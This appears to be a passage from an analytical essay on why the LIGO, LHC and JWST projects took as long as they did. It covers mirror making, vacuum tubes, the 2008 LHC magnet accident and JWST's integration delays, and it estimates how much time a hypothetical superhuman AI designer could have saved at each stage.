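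The firm Axsys bought eight new milling machines to machine the segments. Each segment needed 6,600 hours of machining, or 39 weeks of cutting day and night, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Telescope to look for earliest light*. The 18 segments together needed 118,800 hours, which would have taken eight machines at least 88 weeks running nonstop. With 18 machines, the cutting could have ended after 39 weeks, nearly a year sooner.

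But a faster cutter might have spoiled the mirrors. Machining reduced each segment from 553 to 46 pounds and left 600 pockets on its back, separated by walls as thin as half a millimetre. Cutting leaves stress in the metal, which can make beryllium creep. Axsys therefore removed about half the weight, heated the segment to relieve the stress, cut the front roughly and heated the segment again. Axsys then spent ten weeks finishing the pockets. A designer might have looked for a way to press the powder closer to the segment's final shape, but a new process would have needed its own trials.

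Polishing took longer than any other step. When NASA chose beryllium over glass, it worried mainly about the schedule and the number of staff at Tinsley, the California company that would polish the metal. Each mirror took two years, partly because Tinsley had to work with small computer-controlled tools and measure the mirror repeatedly to avoid removing too much material. With more machines, Tinsley could have polished more mirrors at once, but it would also have needed people who could run them.

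The cold measurement could have lengthened the work further, because Tinsley had to polish a correction for the cold into every segment and many people expected this to take several rounds. Northrop Grumman's programme manager told GovConWire (2010) that a trial segment came out right the first time, as the project's budgets and schedules had assumed. Going by the durations in the table, a second round of polishing, cold measurement and dismantling would have added at least 28 weeks to each mirror. The small test mirrors of the 1990s and early 2000s had already served the purpose that a perfect simulation might have served here.

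The first flight segment finished its final polishing by October 2010, according to SatNews' *Northrop Grumman… Polishing Up The Project (Satellite)* (2010), and all the mirrors were complete in December 2011. With enough machines and trained staff, NASA might have had them up to three and a half years sooner. Saving that time would have mattered when the blanks were new, because Northrop Grumman's programme manager at the time told SpaceNews that the mirror was on the critical path. By the end, the mirror was no longer on the critical path. Technicians attached the last segment to the telescope about four years after the mirrors were complete, so finishing them earlier would only have kept them in storage longer.

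### LIGO's vacuum tubes

LIGO's laser light travels through steel tubes 1.2 m wide, which are kept under high vacuum because each gas molecule that crosses the beam slightly delays part of the light. The two sites needed 16 km of tube. The contractor rolled strips of steel 3 mm thick into spirals and welded the seams to make sections 20 m long, then joined the sections in the field. Workers used helium to check the parts for leaks, and Weiss (2003) reported none in about 50 km of welds.

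LIGO dates the contract for the tube's design to August 1993 and the contract for its manufacture to autumn 1995. Construction had begun at Hanford in July 1994, so the project spent more than a year of construction without a contract to make the tube. Designing the tube instantly might have saved up to a year. Installation at Hanford began in October 1996, and LIGO accepted the last module in February 1998. Installation at Livingston began a year after Hanford's and ended in November 1998. With a second crew and tube mill, LIGO could have equipped both sites at the same time, but this would have brought forward only the Livingston detector.

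The next step was the bake-out, which heated the steel to drive off water clinging to the inside of the tube. That water would otherwise evaporate slowly for years and spoil the vacuum. Engineers wrapped each 2 km module in insulation and passed a current of 1,750 A through the steel until it reached about 150 °C. They kept it hot for 30 days while pumps removed the gas, which had a long way to travel because the pump ports were 250 m apart. On the coldest winter nights the heating needed about 1,100 kVA of electrical power, according to LIGO.

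The eight modules needed eight months of heating in total, but the bakes lasted from October 1998 to June 2000. More heaters and pumps would have let LIGO bake several modules at once. A better calculation of the requirements might also have allowed a shorter, cooler bake. Althouse (1998) calculated that water vapour at the target pressure, about a ten-trillionth of atmospheric pressure, would add a strain noise of 2 × 10⁻²⁵ per √Hz, 150 times below the noise of the initial detectors. LIGO chose this target with later detectors in mind, but its *Water Vapor Outgassing and Readsorption Test Experiment* concludes that even for Advanced LIGO the requirement on the steel was at least ten times stricter than necessary.

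None of this would have made the first detector work much sooner. Hanford's last bake ended in May 1999, and workers were still installing its first interferometer a year later.

### LIGO's mirrors

LIGO's mirrors also passed through a chain of suppliers. The first raw glass arrived in December 1996, the first polished piece in June 1997, and the first coated mirror in May 1998. Technicians then measured its properties, and the first fully tested mirror reached Hanford that December. The last raw glass had arrived in December 1997, but coating continued until June 1999, so the glass supply did not hold up the later mirrors. Polishing and coating took longer, and the mirrors had to be measured before they could go into the vacuum.

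### The years

| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the parts | July 1994 to June 1999, 5 years | April 1998 to November 2006, 8.6 years | September 2003 to December 2011, 8.3 years |
| Slowest work | Vacuum tubes, then mirror polishing and coating | Cable, then coil winding | Mirror polishing |
| Main limits | A late contract; one site after the other | Few firms able to make the cable; training of winders | Polishing speed; number of machines and trained staff |
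| Possible saving from more machines and staff | Up to 1 year, at Livingston only | Up to 1 year, if cable production had also sped up | Up to 3.5 years on the mirrors, none on the launch |
| Possible saving from better design of parts or processes | Up to 1 year | 0 to 2 years (a guess) | Months on the mirrors, none on the launch |

The LHC's column starts with excavation for the ATLAS detector. The possible savings in its last two rows overlap, because both depend on getting the cable sooner. The faults in the helium line add a further zero to one year, which counts as rework. LIGO's column covers the initial detectors. The parts for Advanced LIGO took about two more years.

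## Assembling and testing the whole

JWST's mirrors were complete in December 2011, and the telescope launched ten years later. Integration and testing took most of that decade. GAO reported in 2021 that NASA had split this work into five efforts, which had taken about ten years so far. In one, teams fitted the four science instruments into a single module, and in another they mounted the mirrors on their frame. In the third, they joined the telescope to the instrument module. The fourth covered the sunshield and the spacecraft, the part that carries the solar panels, radios and thrusters. In the last, Northrop Grumman joined the sunshield and spacecraft to the telescope and instruments and tested the complete observatory.

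### A telescope too big for the test chamber

Space engineers prefer to "test as you fly", which means running the complete machine in the conditions it will meet in use. CERN and LIGO could do that by switching their machines on, since they could repair whatever broke. Engineers could not repair JWST after launch or recreate its working conditions on the ground. The open sunshield did not fit into any space-simulation chamber, and a big enough chamber would also have had to keep one side of the observatory at up to 400 K and the other at 55 K or less. Even then, gravity would have bent the lightweight mirror frame and pulled on the sunshield.

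Menzel and colleagues describe how the engineers instead divided the observatory where the temperature changes. They tested the telescope and instruments in extreme cold, and the spacecraft with its folded sunshield at the warmer temperatures of the Sun-facing side. Neither test covered the core, the region between the halves where heat could leak from the warm side to the cold one, so they relied on two tests of full-size copies of it. The refrigerator for the mid-infrared instrument also runs through both halves, with its compressors in the spacecraft and its cold end beside the instrument, so they ran a spare refrigerator with a prototype of the instrument. They used the measurements to correct the computer models of each part, then combined the models to calculate how the whole observatory would behave.

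The models came close on one important measure, how much the optics distort when the telescope turns from its hottest position to its coldest. They predicted a change of 14.6 nm, and engineers measured about 18 nm in space, against a requirement that allowed 54 nm. The models were less accurate about timing. They predicted that the change would take 5 to 6 days to settle, but it took 1.5 to 2.

Models like these represent the telescope as designed, so they can't reveal an overtightened cable or a loose nut. The engineers allowed for such mistakes by giving the telescope spare cooling capacity, and they shook the finished observatory to check the workmanship. A superhuman designer might have made the models good enough to replace some tests of the design, but the tests of workmanship would still have been necessary.

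The unfolding worried reviewers most. Tom Young, a former president of the aerospace firm Martin Marietta, had just reviewed the project for NASA. In July 2018 he told the House science committee that it depended on about 307 items with no backup. The Mars lander of 2012 had just over 70.

### Shaking and cooling the telescope

In December 2016 engineers shook the joined telescope and instruments to imitate a launch. They had started planning the test's 600 vibration sensors two years earlier. Early in the test, the shaking overcame the clamping force on one of the restraints holding a folded mirror wing. The engineers found no damage, but they had to change the test limits. The mirror frame also vibrated more than predicted because its composite material, which the designers had chosen mainly for stability in the cold, absorbed less vibration than expected at room temperature. Technicians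 added dampers afterwards.

The cold test took place in 2017 in Chamber A, a vacuum chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. Engineers hung the telescope from the ceiling with its mirror facing up. They had originally planned a 167-day test. In 2010 a team that reviewed the test plans concluded that 90 days would be enough, with a small loss in how accurately engineers could predict the telescope's performance in space, and NASA's review panel endorsed the advice that year. The test took roughly 100 days and continued through Hurricane Harvey. Engineers spent part of the 100 days cooling and warming the telescope slowly to keep contamination off its sensitive surfaces.

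Cutting 67 days from the plan only required working out which measurements mattered, so a superhuman designer could have done the same and perhaps cut more. But a designer could not have cooled the telescope much faster without risking its mirrors. The test went smoothly partly because engineers had rehearsed it three times with the "pathfinder", a full-size copy of the telescope's centre that carried two spare mirror segments.

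The engineers found two small faults that the models had not predicted. The telescope's focus wobbled over a period of minutes, in step with heaters in a nearby electronics compartment that were straining the structure through cables and test equipment. The frill, a thin plastic film around the mirror that blocks stray light, had too little slack in some sections, which pulled on the mirror frame as they shrank. Technicians loosened the film and the cables, but NASA judged the remaining risk acceptable and did not repeat the test. In orbit the fixes worked almost exactly as expected. Menzel and colleagues blame drawings and assembly procedures that needed more review, so better design could have prevented at least the fault in the frill.

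None of this determined the launch date, because the other half of the observatory, the spacecraft and sunshield, wasn't ready. Both halves were in the same clean room in California by July 2018, but the spacecraft and sunshield still hadn't had their vacuum test in February 2019, so the telescope had waited at least seven months. If the Houston test had not been shortened, the telescope would have waited less.

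### The part that seemed safe

Managers had postponed work on the spacecraft when money was short, because they thought it less risky than the mirrors and instruments. By 2017 the spacecraft was on the critical path. In February 2018 GAO reported that NASA had moved the launch from October 2018 to between March and June 2019, mainly because integrating parts of the spacecraft was taking longer than planned. The project had also used up the spare time in its schedule, partly on the vibration problem.

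The sunshield was the other difficulty. After 107 small devices release its five thin layers, motors and cables pull them tight. Northrop Grumman had practised with a full-size model, but the first unfolding of the real sunshield, in November 2017, went wrong. A curled plastic clip held a cable too long. When the clip let go, the cable went slack, looped around a neighbouring mechanism and snagged. If this had happened in space, the sunshield might not have opened.

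The repair itself was simple, with guards near the springs and clips of a different size, but fitting these to a finished sunshield was much harder. Engineers also checked how every other tensioning cable took up its slack, and rerouted some of them. A perfect simulation might have predicted the snag, but loose cables are hard to simulate, and the snag depended on exactly when a strip of plastic released.

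Unfolding and refolding the sunshield also took much longer than planned. Menzel and colleagues think the rehearsals could have revealed this sooner. They left out the lifts workers had to use on the real sunshield and the precautions they had to take around delicate, easily contaminated hardware. A better planner would probably have included these, which would have given NASA a more realistic schedule but not made the folding any faster.

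### Solvent, wiring and nuts

NASA announced another delay in March 2018 and appointed an independent review board led by Young. In its report, which NASA (2018) published with its own responses, the board observed that "there are no small JWST integration and test problems". To correct a mistake, technicians might have to remove hardware from a crowded, nearly finished spacecraft, repair it, put it back and repeat the tests. NASA estimated that taking out a science instrument could add more than a year to the schedule.

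Three mistakes had done most of the damage:

- Workers cleaned the valves of the propulsion system with a solvent that damaged them. Nobody had asked the valves' manufacturer whether it was suitable. Technicians had to take the valves out of the spacecraft, repair or replace them, and put them back.
- A technician misread a step in a test procedure and connected the wiring wrongly, which put too much voltage on the propulsion system's pressure sensors. The inspector didn't look at the wiring and took the technician's word for it. The repair then took longer than it should have, because the first new welds were defective.
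- Workers fastened the covers that protect the folded sunshield with lock nuts. To keep the bolts from snagging the sunshield, they tightened the nuts only until they were level with the bolt ends, which stopped the nuts from locking properly. After engineers blasted the spacecraft with sound in April 2018, they found loose fasteners inside it.

Young said that human errors had delayed the project by 18 months and added $600 million to its cost, and that the fasteners alone accounted for about six months of the delay, according to The Space Review's *Too big to fail?* (2018). The board recommended a launch date 29 months after October 2018, which would add about $1 billion, so errors caused roughly 60% of both the delay and the extra cost. The project was spending about $600 million every 18 months at that time, which suggests that most of the money added by errors went to keeping the team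 together during the delay.

The team also fell behind on ordinary work, completing on average only about half its scheduled tasks from July 2017 to March 2018. Longer hours would not have helped much, because 70% of the scheduled work already assumed a six- or seven-day week. The second shift had too few experienced people, and the third had even fewer. Some of the engineers who had designed the parts had moved to other projects, because Northrop Grumman ended their responsibility for each part once it had been designed and tested.

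Young gave Congress five causes for the 29-month delay: human errors, hidden faults in finished hardware, lack of experience, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. By lack of experience he mainly meant the sunshield, which had no significant predecessor. Excessive optimism made the schedule too short rather than slowing the work, so some of the 29 months were time the work had always needed.

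### After the review

The board put the chance of being ready by March 2021 at 80%, provided that nobody made another mistake that delayed the work by months. In October 2019 NASA repeated the analysis and found a 12% chance of meeting the same date.

One reason was that two communications units, each with a defective electrical part, had failed in February 2019. Replacing them used up about 17 weeks of schedule reserve. Technicians had to remove part of an equipment panel and work in a tight space, and did not install the new units until March 2020. A designer could have made the units easier to reach, though perhaps not within JWST's limits on mass and volume. Only running the units for long enough could have revealed the bad parts.

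In October 2019 one of the sunshield's release devices failed to open when engineers fired only its backup circuit. It opened on the main circuit, and in flight both would fire, but the engineers investigated anyway because each of the 107 devices had to work. They found several previously unknown ways the device could fail, although it had flown on earlier missions. They changed its design slightly and tightened the rules for assembling and inspecting it. They had also switched from winding the wire by hand to winding it by machine in a larger version of the device, because the quality had varied too much.

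In July 2020 NASA moved the launch to October 2021, citing technical problems and the COVID-19 pandemic. Engineers shook the complete observatory that autumn, then unfolded the sunshield in December for the last time before launch. Both radio transponders proved faulty, one from a bad solder joint and the other from a bad weld. Small tears in the sunshield, patches to prevent more tears and time lost to the pandemic used up 24 days of schedule reserve. GAO noted that by this point most of the remaining tasks had to be done one after another, so extra staff could not have saved much time.

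The rocket, an Ariane 5, then caused another delay. On two flights, engineers had recorded unexpected accelerations when the nose cone separated. Arianespace, the launch company, had to show on at least one other flight that it had solved the problem before it could launch JWST. The telescope left Earth on 25 December 2021, 38 months after the date planned until 2017.

| Delay after October 2018 | Months (approximate) | Kind of lost time |
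|---|---|---|
| Solvent, wiring and other mistakes | 12 | Procedure faults |
| Loose fasteners | 6 | Procedure fault that began as a design decision |
| Sunshield work, optimistic planning and complexity | 11 | Design faults, and folding and test time missing from the plan |
| Failed electronics, other technical problems and the pandemic | 7 | Faulty parts and outside events |
| Rocket problems and last repairs | 2 | Mostly a queue for the rocket |

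The first two rows mostly determine how many of these months a superhuman designer could have saved. Writing a work procedure counts as design thinking, and the review board concluded that poorly written procedures had caused both the solvent and the voltage problems. An AI that wrote every procedure would surely have checked the solvent with the manufacturer, and it might have noticed that a nut level with the end of its bolt doesn't lock. But it could not have made the inspector look at the wiring. Avoiding just the fastener problem would have saved about half a year. Avoiding all the human errors, as well as the snag and the frill, might have saved about two years.

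### Testing the LHC magnet by magnet

CERN could test its magnets one at a time. Engineers cooled each dipole to its working temperature and checked that it performed as required before it went underground. They began in 2004, and the last dipole passed on 1 March 2007, according to Hoist Magazine. That is an average of at least seven dipoles a week. At peak production the factories delivered nine or ten a week, so magnets would have piled up if CERN's test stations had fallen much behind.

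The last dipole left its factory in November 2006 and was ready less than four months later, after being fitted into its cryostat and tested. Even a designer who could have made all the cold tests unnecessary would therefore have saved the LHC no more than about four months. CERN had good reason to run the tests, because they showed how well workers had wound and clamped each coil, which no calculation could have revealed. Engineers would also have had to warm up a long section of the ring to replace a bad magnet in the tunnel.

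Crews lowered the dipoles 50 m through a purpose-built oval shaft, then drove them through the tunnel at 3 km/h. The longest journey was 15 km and took five hours. The tunnel was too narrow for two loads to pass each other, so every delivery depended on where the others were. Better scheduling could have shortened the queues, but widening the tunnel would have taken too long. In all, crews moved more than 35,000 tonnes of equipment and positioned it to within a tenth of a millimetre.

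On 27 March 2007, less than four weeks after the last dipole passed its cold test, engineers found a serious design fault in a different set of magnets. On either side of each collision point, a row of three magnets called an inner triplet squeezes the beams to a tiny width. Engineers were testing one triplet at high pressure to imitate the expansion of helium when a magnet quenches. The supports inside one of the magnets broke at about 20 times atmospheric pressure.

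Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the magnet, traced the failure to its own design. The pressure pushed harder on one end of the magnet than on the other, which left a net force along the beam. Fermilab's engineers had not included this force when they calculated the loads on the supports, and reviewers missed the omission in four design reviews. The missing step was a simple balance of forces, so a superhuman designer would almost certainly have caught it.

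Engineers shortened the repair by finding a way to strengthen the supports without taking the triplets out of the tunnel. In June 2007 CERN cancelled a first low-energy run planned for the end of that year and moved the start of the LHC to 2008, blaming both the triplet problem and an accumulation of small delays. The triplet problem probably accounts for between zero and six months of the delay.

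### The years

LIGO took less time to install. Technicians began installing the first laser at Hanford in September 1998, while contractors were still baking the vacuum tubes, and achieved the first lock in October 2000. Unlike JWST, LIGO was accessible, so engineers could assemble it where it would operate, switch on one part at a time, and open the vacuum chambers when something needed changing.

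| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling and testing | September 1998 to October 2000, 2 years | 2004 to September 2008, about 4.5 years | About 2011 to December 2021, about 10 years |
| Part after the last mirrors or dipoles were made | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 10 years |
| What took the time | Installation, partly alongside the vacuum work | Cold tests, transport and connections in a narrow tunnel | Tests in sequence, refolding the sunshield, repairs |
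| Possible saving from better design and procedures | Months at most (a guess) | 0 to 0.5 years | 0.5 to 2 years |

The second row excludes the time when factories were still making the mirrors or dipoles, so it can be added to the manufacturing years without double-counting. LIGO's column covers only the initial detectors. Installing the advanced ones took another four years, from 2010 to 2014, and was on the critical path.

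## From first switch-on to the first results

When LIGO was inaugurated in November 1999, its mirrors were made and its vacuum tubes were nearly finished. It reached its design sensitivity in 2005 and detected its first gravitational wave in 2015. The LHC's engineers steered a beam around the ring within two hours of starting, but its physicists needed nearly four more years to find the Higgs boson. JWST's first science images were released six and a half months after launch.

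Researchers spent some of that time diagnosing why an instrument performed worse than designed, which is mostly thinking work. They spent some repairing or replacing hardware, and the rest waiting for a signal or for enough data to tell a signal from chance. A superhuman designer could greatly speed up the diagnosis, but could shorten the wait only by making the instrument more sensitive.

### Holding the mirrors in place

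Technicians finished installing the first interferometer, a 2 km one that shares Hanford's tubes with a 4 km one, in May 2000. The first lock took five more months. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, four separate lengths inside the interferometer have to be within about a nanometre of the right value before light can build up, but the hanging mirrors swing by 100 to 1,000 times that distance. If each length is right between a hundredth and a thousandth of the time, all four are right together at most one 100-millionth of the time. The control system therefore steadies the central mirrors first, waits for one arm to drift through the right length and holds it there, and then does the same with the other arm.

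### Finding the noise

Engineers measure how much a noise source contributes by deliberately making it worse. They might add a known flicker to the laser's power and measure how much of it appears in the detector's output, which gives a conversion factor T. If the laser's natural flicker is N, it contributes T × N to the noise. They repeat this for every source they can think of and compare the total with the measured noise. Any gap is due to something they haven't thought of.

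The work is slow because noises from independent sources add as squares. If one source contributes 10 units and another 3, the total is √(10² + 3²) = 10.4. Removing the smaller source only lowers the total to 10, and the team may not notice that source until the larger one is gone. The team therefore has to remove the sources roughly from largest to smallest, and each fix can require new hardware.

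Sound was an early problem at LIGO. The American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2003) reported that staff were making the air conditioning and the fans in the electronics racks quieter, and had bought enclosures to shield the most sensitive optical tables. They also replaced a mirror at Hanford because its anti-reflection coating was losing light.

Ground vibrations at the sites were also stronger than expected, at about ten times the designers' estimate around 40 Hz. LIGO installed an active isolation system at Livingston between March and June 2004, and the American Physical Society's newsletter reported that staff could then tune the detector during the day. Before that, they had presumably been losing much of their working time to ground motion.

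The laser also heated the mirrors. The mirror at the entrance to each arm absorbed between 20 and 60 milliwatts, which turned the glass into a weak lens. The interferometer worked best at about 50 milliwatts of absorbed heat, but the amount varied from mirror to mirror. LIGO corrected for this by shining a second laser on each mirror, heating the centre to strengthen the lens or a ring around the centre to weaken it. A perfect simulation could have predicted the problem and the remedy, but the engineers still had to measure how much each mirror absorbed.

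LIGO summarises its sensitivity as a range, the average distance at which a detector could pick up the merger of two neutron stars. The range is given in megaparsecs (Mpc), each about 3.3 million light years. The number of mergers within reach grows with the cube of the range, because it depends on the volume of space covered.

| Date | Range (Mpc) | Volume compared with the initial detectors' last run |
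|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2003, Hanford's 4 km detector | 1.5 | About 1/3,000 |
| 2009–10, last run of the initial detectors | About 21 | 1 |
| May 2015, Advanced LIGO | More than 50 | About 13 or more |
| September 2015 to January 2016, Advanced LIGO | 70–80 | About 40 |

LIGO's initial detectors took between four and a half and five years to get from first lock to design sensitivity, depending on which of the project's two dates for reaching it is right. All the large interferometers of that generation took several years to tune, according to *Gravitational Radiation Detection with Laser Interferometry* (2013). At design sensitivity, known noise sources explained LIGO's noise very well above 150 Hz, and to within a factor of two between 40 and 100 Hz.

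A superhuman designer would have worked out the causes faster and might have saved between one and four of those years. That range is a guess, because the record doesn't separate the time spent looking for causes from the time spent installing equipment. The designer would probably not have brought the first detection forward by as much, because work on the later detectors also had to wait for their laser and funding.

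### Advanced LIGO

The initial detectors collected a year's worth of data at design sensitivity between November 2005 and October 2007 and found no gravitational waves. After a later run with upgraded hardware ended in October 2010, crews began replacing almost everything inside the vacuum system. The new detectors used the multiple pendulums and signal recycling conceived in the 1980s. Crews tested the pieces as they went, and locked a single 4 km arm in 2012. They finished at Livingston in April 2014 and at Hanford that October.

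Tuning went much faster this time. Livingston held a two-hour lock in May 2014 and passed the initial detectors' sensitivity in July, three months after installation ended. Experience must have helped, since many of the problems were familiar and the team had detailed noise models, according to the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2015). But this comparison overstates how much faster tuning became, because a detector designed to be ten times more sensitive can match the old one while still performing far below its design.

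Advanced LIGO was far from finished when it first detected gravitational waves. Martynov, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Advanced LIGO Detectors*, reported that the arms held 100 kW of light instead of the planned 800 kW, and that the largest source of noise between 20 and 100 Hz was still unidentified. Even so, the strain noise near 100 Hz was 8 × 10⁻²⁴ per √Hz, three to four times lower than in the initial detectors' last run.

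On 14 September 2015, at the very start of the first observing run, both LIGO detectors recorded the merger of two black holes, each about 35 times as massive as the Sun. For mergers of this kind, the new detectors could search about 70 times as much space as the initial ones, so five days of observing covered as much as a year had before. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, calculated that the first 16 days with both detectors running covered more volume multiplied by time than all the earlier runs combined. For LIGO, improving sensitivity was by far the best way to shorten the wait for a signal.

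### The accident at the LHC

The LHC's first beam went around the ring within two hours on 10 September 2008, a stage that CERN recalls took two months with LEP. The cooling system had failed the night before and recovered only that morning. But engineers had tested only seven of the ring's eight sectors at full energy. They left the final tests of the eighth until after the celebrations, although those tests needed no beam.

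Around midday on 19 September, operators were raising the current in that sector's chain of 154 dipoles by 10 amperes a second, towards 9,300 A. At about 8,700 A, a joint between a dipole and a neighbouring focusing magnet failed. Lamont (2009), in *LHC*, put its resistance at 220 nano-ohms, compared with about 0.3 for a good joint. The heat released in a joint is the current squared times the resistance, so this one was producing 8,700² × 220 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 17 watts instead of 0.02, which was enough to stop the cable from superconducting.

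In a good joint, the current would then have moved into the copper around the cable, but this joint had bad contact with the copper, so it overheated and melted. Within a second, an electric arc punctured the helium vessel, and helium rushed into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. CERN (2008) described what happened next in its first analysis. Relief valves opened but could not keep the pressure below the limit of 1.5 atmospheres. The gas pushed on the barriers that divide the insulating vacuum into sections, and the magnets attached to those barriers broke their anchors in the concrete floor. As they moved, they dragged neighbouring dipoles off their supports. Soot from the arcs got into the beam pipes. The damage extended for 600 m according to CERN's history, or 400 m according to *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025).

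After cold helium leaked into the LHC tunnel, a graduate student on shift logged the forecast "No beam for at least one week" (*A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle*, 2014). So much helium had escaped that nobody could enter the damaged part of the tunnel for about three weeks (Conway, *Delay for the LHC*, 2008).

### Fourteen months of repair

CERN's engineers understood most of the accident by December. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) says the exact origin "will always remain speculative", because the arc had destroyed the joint. The engineers reproduced similar faults in the laboratory by deliberately making bad joints.

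CERN took 53 magnets out of the tunnel. Thirty dipoles and nine focusing magnets needed new cold masses, and there were enough spares. Every magnet went through the cold tests again before going back. CERN planned to have the sector ready for testing by the end of June 2009, and all the magnets were back in place by the end of May.

The restart was now waiting on a new system that CERN wanted for detecting bad joints anywhere in the ring, rather than on the broken sector. The system needed about 2,000 crates of new electronics and 160 km of cable, and Lamont wrote that installing and testing it was very much on the critical path. Engineers also began cutting large new relief ports into the dipoles' vacuum vessels, which would eventually give the gas 40 times as much area to escape through. They could do this only where the magnets were at room temperature, so in 2009 they fitted the ports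 in half the ring. Beams circulated again that November.

A superhuman designer would have had several chances to prevent this. Someone worked out the bad joint's resistance from temperature records, which must predate the accident because the accident destroyed the joint. An AI that read every sensor might have noticed the warm spot in time. It might also have chosen bigger valves. *Advanced engineering design as practiced today* (2012), an account from the viewpoint of CERN's industrial liaison officer, argues that the joint's design was also flawed, because one step in making it risked reheating and destroying the connection inside.

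Spotting the bad joint would not have saved all 14 months, because engineers would still have had to warm the sector, remake the joint and cool everything down again, which takes months. They would also have wanted to check the other joints. Evans thinks the accident even helped the experiments, because their physicists used the time to calibrate the detectors with cosmic rays and could then start much faster.

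### Running at half energy

In the spring of 2009 CERN also found that the copper in some joints was poorly connected, which would leave the current without a safe path if the cable there stopped superconducting. Engineers could measure this accurately only at room temperature, when the current flows through the copper. They checked the four warm sectors and redid the worst joints. CERN could then either spend many more months warming and opening the rest of the ring or run at an energy too low for a bad joint to burn.

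CERN chose to run the LHC below its design energy of 7 TeV per beam. The target in May 2009 was 5 TeV, but physics began in March 2010 at 3.5 TeV. *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (2025) explains that operators used this period to check all the connections between magnets. They found several more weak ones, so CERN had to repair the joints systematically before it could approach full energy. It made the repairs in a long shutdown that began in 2013.

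The magnets also needed retraining. Every dipole had reached its operating field on the surface, but many lost part of their training after warming up and moving into the tunnel. When CERN raised the energy to 6.5 TeV in 2015, the dipoles quenched well over a hundred times on the way up, and the cooling system needed hours to recover from each quench. This didn't delay the Higgs discovery, because the dipoles ran at only 4.2 tesla at 3.5 TeV and 4.8 tesla at the 4 TeV used in 2012, far below the fields at which they usually quenched.

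### Collecting enough Higgs bosons

The LHC makes Higgs bosons rarely, about one in every few billion collisions. The number to expect is

N = σ × L,

where σ, the cross-section, measures how likely a collision is to make the particle, and L, the integrated luminosity, measures how much colliding the beams have done. At the energies of 2011 and 2012, σ was about 20 picobarns. By July 2012 each of the two main detectors had collected about 10,000 inverse picobarns of data, so each had seen about 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 Higgs bosons.

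Most of the 200,000 Higgs bosons were useless, because they decayed into particles that ordinary collisions also make in huge numbers. Only about 0.23%, or 460, decay into two photons, and perhaps 200 of those would pass the physicists' selection. They would sit among about 6,000 ordinary photon pairs of similar energy. That background varies at random by about √6,000 ≈ 77, so the signal is 2.6 times the typical random variation. Physicists claim a discovery at five times. With a quarter of the data, 50 signal pairs would sit among 1,500 ordinary ones, and the ratio would be only 1.3, so doubling the ratio takes four times the data. ATLAS and CMS reached five by combining the photon pairs with other decays, especially a very rare one into four electrons or muons, which has little background.

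The time this took depended mostly on how fast operators could raise the beams' intensity. In 2009 Lamont thought a luminosity of 10³² per square centimetre per second would be encouraging for the first run. At that luminosity the LHC makes a Higgs boson every eight minutes and would need more than three years of nonstop running to make 200,000. By mid-2012 the peak luminosity was about 70 times higher, enough to make one every seven seconds, or 200,000 in 17 days. In 2010, the first year of physics, the LHC delivered about half a percent of the data that the discovery needed.

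Operators raised the intensity in steps because the beams could damage the machine. Lamont warned that even a weak beam could cause damage at 5 TeV, and that CERN had to test the protection systems fully before going further. Better planning might have shortened some of the steps, but operators needed a real beam to find out whether the protection systems worked.

The lower energy also caused delay. At the full design energy, σ would have been about two and a half times larger, and the detectors would have had their 200,000 Higgs bosons by the autumn of 2011. But the ordinary background would also have grown, and the magnets would have needed retraining first, so running at full energy would probably have saved half a year at most.

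### Why JWST was quick

JWST launched on 25 December 2021 and finished commissioning on 12 July 2022. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (Rigby, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) found that the telescope performed better than expected in almost every respect.

Part of those months was unavoidable travel and cooling time. The telescope took a month to reach its orbit, and the mid-infrared instrument did not reach its working temperature until April. Meanwhile, engineers aligned the 18 mirror segments, each with its own motors, using software they had practised with on the scale model. A faster thinker might have saved a few weeks.

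JWST's commissioning was short mainly because engineers had spent ten years looking for faults on the ground, where they could still fix them. LIGO's team had to do most of that work after switch-on, because a 4 km interferometer can only be fully tested once it is built. JWST also didn't have to wait for a signal. Galaxies shine all the time, and a long enough exposure reveals even a faint one, whereas LIGO could detect a black hole merger only when one happened.

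### The years

| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-on or launch to first major result | October 2000 to September 2015, 15 years | September 2008 to July 2012, 3.8 years | December 2021 to July 2022, 0.5 years |
| Diagnosis and tuning | 5 to 6 years | About 0.6 years | 0.5 years, including cooling |
| Repair or new hardware | About 6 years | About 0.9 years | None |
| Collecting data | About 3 years | 2.3 years | Days |
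| Possible saving from better design and diagnosis | 0 to 0.5 years; 1 to 4 more if laser and money had also come sooner | 0 to 1.5 years | Weeks |

LIGO's hardware years include four years installing the advanced detectors and nearly two years upgrading the initial ones. LIGO's years from 2005 to 2010 can't be added to the time spent waiting for Advanced LIGO's funding or making its parts, because they overlap with both. The LHC's diagnosis row combines three months of investigation with the four months between the return of the beams and the start of physics.

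## What the instruments cost and why time costs money

JWST cost NASA about $9.7 billion. CERN spent about 5 billion Swiss francs on the LHC accelerator, and LIGO's buildings and two generations of detectors cost about $500 million. A superhuman designer could have saved some of that money by doing the engineers' design work for free, and some by finishing the projects sooner.

The totals are hard to compare because agencies count different things and add up money from different years. CERN's *Cost comparisons* lists the Hubble telescope's cost at launch as $1.5 billion. NASA's 2010 review panel put it at $4.7 billion in 2010 dollars, and inflation probably explains only part of the difference.

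### What each total includes

| | Official cost | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial LIGO | $297 million (approved in 1994) | Buildings, vacuum system, detectors, research | Early prototypes, operation |
| Advanced LIGO | $205 million (completed in 2015) | Design, manufacture and installation of new detectors | Reused buildings and vacuum system, operation |
| LHC accelerator | 4,980 million francs | CERN's staff, materials, research, work on the older accelerators that feed the LHC, tests | Reused tunnel, operation |
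| LHC detectors and computing | 1,530 million francs | CERN's share, with staff | Other institutes' shares |
| JWST | $9.7 billion (2021 estimate) | Design, development and operation | The European rocket |

The figure for initial LIGO is the amount the National Science Board approved. NBC News' *Advanced LIGO Facility Hits Milestone in Hunt for Gravitational Waves* gives $365 million for the system that began operating in 2002, without explaining the difference. The figure for Advanced LIGO comes from the NSF. According to the award abstract on Grantome, that project cost less than a new observatory because it kept the buildings and vacuum equipment.

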